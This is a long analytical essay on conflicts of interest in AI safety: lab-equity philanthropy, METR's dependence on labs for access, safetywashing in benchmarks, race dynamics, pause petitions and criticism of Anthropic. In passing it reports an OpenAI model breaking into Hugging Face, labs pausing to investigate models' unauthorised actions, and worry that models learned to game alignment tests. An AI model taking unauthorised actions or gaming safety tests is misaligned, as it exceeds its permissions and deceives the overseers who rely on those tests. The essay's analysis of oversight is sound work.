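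Anthropic's 5,300 employees may also give a lot. The company matches their gifts of equity with its own shares, although many of them can't sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027. Anthropic encourages new hires to commit part of their equity to charity, according to *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), and some employees reportedly plan to support organisations linked to effective altruism. The philosopher Kathleen Stock, in *Effective Altruism's big payday* (2026), cites a former employee who remembered an interviewer asking whether he would give away two-thirds of his equity, and who wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer. Shultz and Stock both dislike effective altruism, but the pledges they describe are real. A safety group that receives such gifts will have donors who work for a company it may have to criticise.

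The field's older donors have similar ties. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose money built Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told the *New York Times*. But if the non-profit has kept the shares, the amount it can give away still depends on Anthropic's share price.

Labs also make grants directly. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists to set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. That December OpenAI offered $10 million in grants, some of it from Eric Schmidt, for research on controlling superhuman AI. Lab founders and employees could now give much more than these amounts.

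An invented example shows how this can affect a grantee. A donor owns $1 billion of shares in one lab and $250 million of other investments, and gives away 4% of the total each year. A safety organisation receives 12% of those gifts, or $6 million, and raises another $4 million elsewhere. Each employee costs it $200,000.

| Lab's share price | Donor's wealth | Donor's grant | Total budget | Staff |
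|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | $750 million | $3.6 million | $7.6 million | 38 |
| Stays the same | $1.25 billion | $6 million | $10 million | 50 |
| Doubles | $2.25 billion | $10.8 million | $14.8 million | 74 |

If the organisation published a report that knocked 1% off the lab's share price, it would lose $48,000 a year, about a quarter of one employee's cost, so it has little financial reason to suppress the report. But a successful campaign to halt the training of larger models might halve the share price and force the organisation to cut 12 jobs, even if the donor supported the campaign and never interfered. Those 12 people would struggle to find similar work because other groups with similar donors would be cutting staff at the same time.

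Donors who fear AI can still defend owning shares in AI companies. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has described a strategy called *mission hedging*, in which philanthropists invest in the industry whose harms they want to reduce. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and the donor has more to spend when the danger is greatest, while a donor whose shares do poorly because AI stalls also needs less money. The strategy works well against the risk of a fast, profitable race, but badly if the shares fall because of a disaster or because governments impose a slowdown that somebody then has to monitor.

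### Where safety researchers go to work

The expectation of imminent AGI helps labs recruit people who fear AGI. Someone who expects it in three years, rather than 20, doesn't have time to spend five on a doctorate and then build a research group, and may want to work at a lab that is building it. The lab can offer that person a high salary, the newest models, a lot of computing power and perhaps some influence over what the company does.

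The field's training programmes also supply staff to organisations other than the labs. MATS, a Berkeley programme that pairs new researchers with established ones, checked in 2025 what people who had finished before that year were doing. About 80% still worked on AI safety. Of these, 34% were at non-profits and 27% at companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest were independent or worked in universities and government. About a tenth of all alumni worked on making AI more capable, only a handful of them at frontier labs. MATS compiled the figures itself from public profiles, and they don't show how many of those at non-profits had applied to a lab first.

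The labs, and Anthropic in particular, keep most of the staff they hire. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. A sense of mission may explain some of this, but so may the rapid rise in the value of employees' shares.

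The careers adviser 80,000 Hours has become warier of lab jobs. It used to list a fairly broad range of jobs at OpenAI, partly because they would give people useful experience. In 2024, after several prominent safety researchers left OpenAI, it limited those listings to jobs it considered relevant to safety or security. It still thinks working at a leading lab can be a very good choice for some people, but it warns that some roles could do substantial harm.

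Senior people have also moved from funders to labs. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped run it until July 2023, according to its *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. He joined OpenAI's board as part of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. When he left for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was no longer very involved in grantmaking and wanted to be explicit about that.

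By October 2025 Karnofsky was working on safety at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. He and three colleagues wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). They judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Few people had thought about such risks for as long as Karnofsky, so Anthropic had good reason to hire him, but it would be unreasonable to ask outsiders to rely on his word alone. Anthropic published two reviews of the report, its own and one by METR.

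The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, after almost seven years. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that he would help design the document that sets out Claude's character. He also disclosed that he had shown the post to both employers' communications staff before publishing it. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but he recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

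A reader asked why he would accept shares at all, since he might lose a huge sum if his work suggested that training or releasing a model was unsafe. An employee can answer that the shares don't affect such decisions much and that the money will do good when donated. But it is hard for the employee to know whether the first claim is true, let alone prove it. Anthropic could remove most of the conflict by replacing safety staff's shares with the same amount in cash. If it withheld the shares without replacing them, it would pay people less to work on safety than to make models more capable.

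High pay at the labs also affects independent groups. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an undated appeal for donations, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR needs staff who might otherwise work at a frontier lab and that "skyrocketing" pay there makes hiring them harder. Investors who expect AGI are therefore making independent evaluation more expensive. Some people still choose to work at METR, including Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra, who once ran grantmaking for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy.

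### Access by permission

An outside evaluator can test any model a lab sells to the public. But much of what it needs to know concerns models the lab uses only internally, including how the lab trained them and whether its staff would notice if one misbehaved. The evaluator relies on the lab for this information. METR has acknowledged this dependence for some time. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said its future as an auditor depended partly on whether frontier labs would be keen to work with it and give it enough access.

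In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced its process and some of its judgement calls. This is unusually direct evidence that dependence can affect careful people. However, few organisations disclose such influence, and one that does is probably also trying to correct for it.

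METR has been willing to criticize frontier labs publicly. METR (2026) found in May that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It then published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

METR's review of another Anthropic report, on the risk of harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models, came out in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe in July had been low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted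 any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented, but kept their conclusions.

One favourable outcome does not make a veto harmless, because a company can allow one critical review and block a worse one. If the contract also forbids the evaluator to mention the veto, the public will never know. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave up its veto for later work. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic may demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data or details of a model's design, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, which is somewhat generous to Anthropic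 because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

The next assessment showed that an evaluator with more access may also have more to keep confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR was free to give its overall conclusions and published a table describing what it had and had not been able to discuss. Anthropic's reason is sensible for anyone who fears a race, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

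On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. News coverage focused on the pace of development. ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

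METR published this finding two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, although it was embarrassing for the company. Publishing it is weaker evidence of METR's independence than publishing a finding that would have frightened shareholders, because investors who want Anthropic to build AGI first may have welcomed it.

### Who decides what counts as safety research?

OpenAI's 2023 grants paid for work on problems that its Superalignment team had chosen, including how a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when some grantees had presumably only just started. The problems were worth studying, but academics had taken up a research agenda that OpenAI had trouble sustaining for a year.

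Funders and forums can also steer a field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how ideas from effective altruism and the study of existential risk became the basis of a new research field with its own *epistemic culture*, or shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. According to the paper, this culture spreads through careers advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions, which reinforce one another. For example, a short timeline could go unquestioned, without anyone being dishonest, if a student reads it on a forum, takes advice from someone who believes it, wins a grant to study its implications and publishes a paper that other students discuss on the forum.

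Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe this community in depth but did not examine parallel ones, such as researchers who study the harms AI already causes. Their work therefore can't show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields, most of which also have favourite funders, conferences and assumptions. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws a stronger conclusion from the study: that this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. That was easier to argue when only a few hundred people worked in the field and most knew one another than it is now, when governments employ over a hundred people in the field.

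Universities might ask different questions from the labs, but they are less able to build their own models than they used to be. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an academic could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors less than a decade ago, but frontier models now cost far more than a university can spend. Safety researchers also developed much of their thinking outside academia. This freed them from slow journals and departmental boundaries, but Transformer suggests they may also have given up some of academia's strengths.

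How AI safety is defined affects who gets the field's money. The simplest definition covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that researchers and organisations often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. They prefer the simple definition because it would make people judge work on bias, privacy and extinction by its merits. The drawback of a broad definition is that almost any improvement to a product can qualify as safety work.

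In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of language models a capabilities score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. Results on about half of the safety tests were closely correlated with general ability or with the computing power used in training. A lab could raise its score on such a test by building a bigger model and then announce progress on safety.

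Scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a 79% correlation with general ability. Resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, had a negative correlation with general ability of between 28% and 43%, depending on the type of attack. More capable models also contained more information that could help someone make a weapon. Progress on jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge therefore had to come from something other than making models more capable.

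The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a popular measure, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A weak model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.24. A stronger model that is right 90% of the time but always claims 99% confidence is overconfident, yet scores 0.098. The scores alone would make the overconfident model look much better calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20% for a measure that isolates calibration.

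The researchers suggested three causes of safetywashing. People label almost anything a famous safety team publishes as safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe ordinary work as safety work to win grants. Their data show that the tests make safetywashing possible, but not how often it happens or why. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which is funded partly by the same donors, so the criticism came from inside the field. They also criticised ETHICS, a test that the center's director had helped create.

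The correlations are dated, since the strongest systems in the study were open models from early 2024. Bigger models got better scores then partly because they were more capable. In 2025, some of the same researchers released MASK, a test that measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, separately from how much it knows. They found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. By September 2026, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, was worried about a different problem, that training may have taught models to do well on alignment tests without making them any safer. Even a carefully designed test might by then mostly measure how well a model had learned to pass it.

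### What protects an evaluator?

METR's funding rules are stricter than those of most groups in the field. It accepts no payment from AI companies and, according to its website, no donations made "by or at the direction of" frontier lab employees. Barnes's undated appeal described a looser rule, which let employees other than senior decision-makers donate as long as their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. Anthropic's staff will soon have billions to give away, so the stricter rule may cost METR a lot of money, which is a good reason to take the rule seriously.

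The rules still leave gaps. The companies give METR a significant amount of free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt founded with his wife, Wendy, and it has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Schmidt and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first round. The ban doesn't apply to them because they are not employees, but if they have kept their shares, some of METR's money still comes from people who gain when Anthropic does. The best protection against this is that METR has many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and traders at Jane Street.

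METR also promises to disclose any conflicts of interest that it can't avoid. Disclosure lets readers discount a judgement, but they have to guess by how much. Recusal keeps the person with the conflict out of the decision by leaving it to somebody else. This is difficult in a field this small, because the people who know enough to take over have often had the same employer or funder as the person who stepped aside, or lived with them.

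Safety groups can also seek public money. Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, which also has a small contract with the European AI Office. But governments have their own interests. Singapore and Qatar have bought shares in Anthropic through state investment funds, and many other countries want AI companies to build data centres and create jobs there. An election can also change a government's policy on safety. A group funded by donors, foundations and several governments can risk offending any one of them.

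None of this gives an evaluator a right to enter a lab. Illinois will go further from 2028 by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It is the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These developers will no longer be able to refuse an audit, but they could still influence the result if they are free to choose and pay the auditor.

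In a 2013 study, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested how much it matters who hires and pays an auditor, using factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

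Illinois could copy that system by charging the labs a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Checking the auditors' work would be much harder than in Gujarat, where a second inspector could measure smoke from the same chimney. Cotra points out that labs don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Unless researchers develop such a method by 2028, auditors may be able to do little more than check whether each lab has followed its own rules.

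## Has the shared expectation limited what safety groups ask for?

An evaluator can find serious faults in a lab's risk report without asking the lab to stop building AI. Many safety advocates haven't asked labs to stop either, partly because of who pays them and partly because they accept an argument that asking would be useless or even dangerous.

The argument is that AGI is coming soon, whoever builds it, and that a careful builder is less likely to cause a catastrophe than a careless one but can influence what happens only from the frontier. On this view, people who fear AI should help the careful builder, or at least not slow it down.

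Altman made part of this case to Musk in 2015. Anthropic's founders made all of it in 2021, and the company still does. In a passage that the forum commenter kouteiheika quotes, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", labs focused on safety should be at the frontier.

### Would somebody else build it anyway?

Critics reply that this belief is partly self-fulfilling, because each lab can treat its rivals' spending as proof of it, as the membrane firms did.

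Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a well-known game. Everyone may be safer if all of them slow down, but a lab that slows alone risks defeat. In a true prisoner's dilemma, however, a lab would rather race even if it knew that its rivals would slow down. Many people at the labs say they would prefer a joint slowdown to winning a race. Game theorists call that an *assurance game*, and it can end differently. This table gives invented scores for how well each outcome suits one lab with one rival:

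| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows | 3 | 0 |
| Lab races, prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Lab races, assurance game | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains one point more by racing whatever its rival does, so only a penalty can get it to slow down. In the assurance game, a lab should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Two labs that would both prefer a slowdown will still race if each is convinced the other will. Repeatedly telling them that AGI is coming whoever builds it makes that outcome more likely.

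But there are more than two labs. If a company has six rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all six do is only 53%. American companies also can't easily check what their Chinese rivals are doing. Anthropic's experience in 2022 supports the pessimists too. It held Claude back to avoid starting a race, but OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

A single lab therefore has good reason to think that holding back on its own would achieve little. That doesn't make AGI inevitable, because governments could restrain all the labs at once, for example by controlling the supply of chips. Advocates make a mistake if they treat a lab's reason for not stopping alone as a reason not to ask governments to stop every lab.

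### Is a careful builder any safer?

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she accuses Anthropic of popularising the "premature idea" that someone can build superintelligence safely, when nobody, including Anthropic, knows this. She thinks the company does the same harm as its rivals and also makes that harm look acceptable.

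Some Anthropic staff partly agree with her about the science. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

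A careful builder makes the biggest difference when the problem is hard but solvable. If it is easy, a careless lab would probably manage too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judges Anthropic great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and thinks things look grim for everyone if they are beyond those methods.

A careful lab is also another competitor, which may speed everyone up. Suppose a careless winner would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one 15%, and the careful lab has a one-in-three chance of winning. Its chance of winning lowers the overall risk by about 1.7 percentage points. But if the extra competition brings AGI forward by three months, and each lost month of preparation adds 0.6 points of risk, that adds 1.8 points, so the overall risk rises slightly. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, so people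 who agree that Anthropic is the most careful lab can still disagree about whether it should exist.

### Does a careful builder have to lead?

Dario Amodei thinks a careful lab can do a lot of good without winning. He calls his strategy the "race to the top". He expects that if one company shows it can build AI responsibly and still succeed, others will come under pressure to match it. In October 2026 he wrote that this works much better when the company is at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly.

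There is some evidence that an AI lab can influence its rivals' safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and within eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies. They would probably have paid less attention to a small institute with no products.

A company that must stay at the frontier can't keep any promise that would make it fall behind. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, listed nine complaints against Anthropic that month, including a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled that one better. But the comment follows naturally from his strategy, and any lab could use the same reasoning to justify skipping any precaution that slowed it down.

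Safety researchers who join a lab may also make it look safe to officials and other recruits, and they become much less likely to campaign against it. But they also learn things that outsiders can't. When a former colleague accused Anthropic of recklessness in September 2026, Hubinger and Marks made the accusation far more credible by confirming parts of it while they still worked there. Insiders' knowledge is useful in this way only if they are willing to speak and enough people outside are free to act on what they hear.

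### The pause letter and those who declined it

Some people who expected AGI soon did not accept this argument. In a letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to start immediately and to be verifiable by outsiders, and it wanted governments to impose one if the labs refused.

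More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell (co-author of the standard textbook on AI) and Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round two years earlier and was now asking it to stop. Elon Musk also signed, about two weeks after he incorporated an AI company, xAI.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter. Altman said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. None of the three companies announced a pause.

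Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton, who both feared AI, also declined to sign the letter, for opposite reasons. Yudkowsky thought it asked for too little, and called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt. Hinton later said he hadn't signed because people in China would carry on if Americans stopped, and because a pause would be hard to verify. He had just left Google and had no lab to protect, so he is a fairly clear example of someone who declined to ask for a pause because of the argument itself rather than a salary.

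Two months later, the Center for AI Safety instead published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It did not ask anyone to stop anything, and the heads of all three labs signed it.

### What Anthropic changed in SB 1047

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which the center had helped draft. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a company for negligent safety practices before any disaster happened.

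OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic said it would support the bill only with changes. It wanted the law to punish companies for disasters they caused and let them choose their own precautions. In August, legislators removed the attorney general's power to sue for negligence before any harm occurred, as Anthropic had suggested, and also dropped a planned state agency. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he was not certain. Hinton, Bengio, Musk and more than 100 current and former lab employees supported the bill more firmly, but Newsom vetoed it.

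*Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) complains that Anthropic refused to back the bill until legislators had removed key provisions. That is accurate, though the bill's sponsors also kept supporting the weaker version. Both the sponsors and Anthropic could see that the bill had a better chance with one frontier lab behind it. Anthropic had unusual influence over the wording because it was the only leading lab whose support seemed possible.

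SB 1047 counts against the idea that the shared expectation made safety groups timid, because they asked for a binding law that three of the largest AI companies opposed. But California's next attempt, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires much less. Companies must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in that law and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

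### A ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made its largest demand so far, a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments would lift it only after scientists broadly agreed that development could be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported going ahead. The prohibition had no end date, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause.

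Hinton signed this time, as did Bengio and Russell. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry. The number of signatures later passed 100,000, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic again did not sign.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in the Trump White House, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. He had a point, because someone would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it, decide which research led towards it, and enforce the ban in countries that had not agreed to one. Supporters could answer that a campaign can set a goal with a short public statement before lawyers work out the details, as campaigns against weapons have done.

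Neither this demand nor the 2023 letter came from people who thought AGI was far away. Someone who expects superintelligence in 50 years has little reason to seek a ban now. The expectation of imminent AGI has supported both the most drastic demands and the most accommodating ones, depending on whether people believed that anyone could stop the race.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

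Anthropic's 2023 policy had required the company to pause training or delay release if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, until the safeguards caught up. The company's supporters saw this promise as the best evidence that it would not put staying at the frontier above everything else.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now commits to regular risk reports and a public plan for improving its safeguards.

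Its main reason was that a lab that stopped alone would fall behind less careful developers, which might make the world less safe. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that tests of dangerous abilities often gave unclear results. Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

These are serious reasons, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and anyone could have predicted then that stopping alone would put it at a disadvantage. The promise was worth something because keeping it would require that sacrifice. A company that drops such a promise as the time to keep it approaches also makes its next promise less believable. Rivals may loosen their own policies in response, which could reverse the race to the top.

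The events of the summer also showed that a lab can pause briefly without falling behind its competitors. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, according to Nolan. OpenAI began training a significantly stronger model on 28 August. This does not refute Anthropic's reasoning, because a lab can survive a pause of several weeks far more easily than one of a year.

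### What could lab employees agree to ask for?

Under its new policy, the only demand Anthropic could fully support was a slowdown that applied to everyone. Axios reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) describes the proposal as an agreement to temporarily stop, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models.

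Employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford, who leads policy at the AI Policy Network, said the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause".

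They did want the option of one. The tools they asked for would mostly help labs check on one another, which is what players in an assurance game need. If the labs are instead in a prisoner's dilemma, they will also need penalties, which the petition did not mention.

Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, and Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes early figures that Andrew Trask compiled from the petition and LinkedIn:

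| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's employees were about five times as likely to sign the petition as Google's. That fits Anthropic's reputation for hiring people who worry about AI, although nine in ten of its employees had not signed. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Neither he nor Nolan names Altman or Demis Hassabis among the prominent signers, though OpenAI endorsed the petition.

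OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the petition, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Even so, nearly a quarter of the signers (267 of 1,134) in an early copy, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), were anonymous, unwilling to be seen supporting a request that their employers mostly supported.

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the text clause by clause. He was glad it existed and praised its frankness about automated research, but thought it far too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, someone would close it immediately, and nobody would begin by promising better commutes. He would have preferred the employees to write that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

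Mowshowitz preferred that sentence too, but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signatories. He judged that the petition's organisers had asked for about as much as they could while keeping so many important signatories. One reader, who occasionally speaks to policymakers, commented on his post that signals like this give policymakers cover to act. Another doubted the petition would work, because employees have more power over their managers than over Washington.

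Since 2023, advocates have repeatedly had to choose between making a strong demand and getting the labs' leaders to sign. The heads of the leading labs signed or endorsed a sentence about extinction and a request to prepare, but they did not sign the calls for a six-month pause or a ban. An advocate who thinks only the labs can persuade a government will settle for the weaker request, while one who thinks the public can persuade one has less reason to settle.

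### Coxon leaves

Jacob Coxon and Hubinger signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Less than six weeks later, on 7 September, Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

In criticizing Anthropic, he directly challenged the argument for a careful builder. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. Anthropic's staff understood them well, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He asked researchers at the labs whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to demand different conditions.

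Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, and estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10%. He was worried about future superintelligence, and said the risk from current models was low. Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

The post drew more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024, and about a million when Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence.

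The size of the audience is not evidence that Coxon was right. Lichtenberg suggests that many Americans were ready to listen because they had already turned against data centres. He also describes an *availability cascade*, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. But the response weakens one excuse for modest demands, that the public and politicians would dismiss anything stronger.

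Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It supported a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to jointly pace the release of powerful models. It also cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, from which it had removed the promise to pause seven months earlier. Five days after Coxon's post, Amodei published his essay asking the whole industry to slow down.

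### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). Its signers concluded that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public".

The first list of signers included Soares, the Future of Life Institute's Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the founders of several groups that campaign for a pause, and prominent scientists and lawyers. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

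*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports three charges from the center's announcement. Anthropic does not seem to have answered them one by one. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought to create a race to the top on safety and remained true to its vision. But Amodei's October reply to Calvin addresses many of the same issues.

The center accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic did both in its S-1. The company could answer that the two are consistent because it wants a slowdown for everyone and intends to compete until there is one. Outsiders can't test that answer until somebody offers Anthropic a binding agreement that would require it to give up its lead.

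Critics are right that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy by dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. The company disputes only whether keeping the promise would have made anyone safer.

The accusation that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills is partly fair. Legislators weakened SB 1047 on its advice. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. It would have overridden a good deal of state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better. But a company that only wanted weak rules would not have made all the decisions that he said had lost Anthropic money or political favour, such as supporting SB 53, delaying Mythos, blocking questions that might help someone make a biological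 weapon, and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

The signers' motives also differ. Some, like Tegmark, want much stricter rules, while others, like Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, have opposed them. Both sides could endorse the complaint that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation", since one could take it to mean too little regulation and the other too much. Some signers also have ties to Anthropic's competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, has advised xAI for a token salary.

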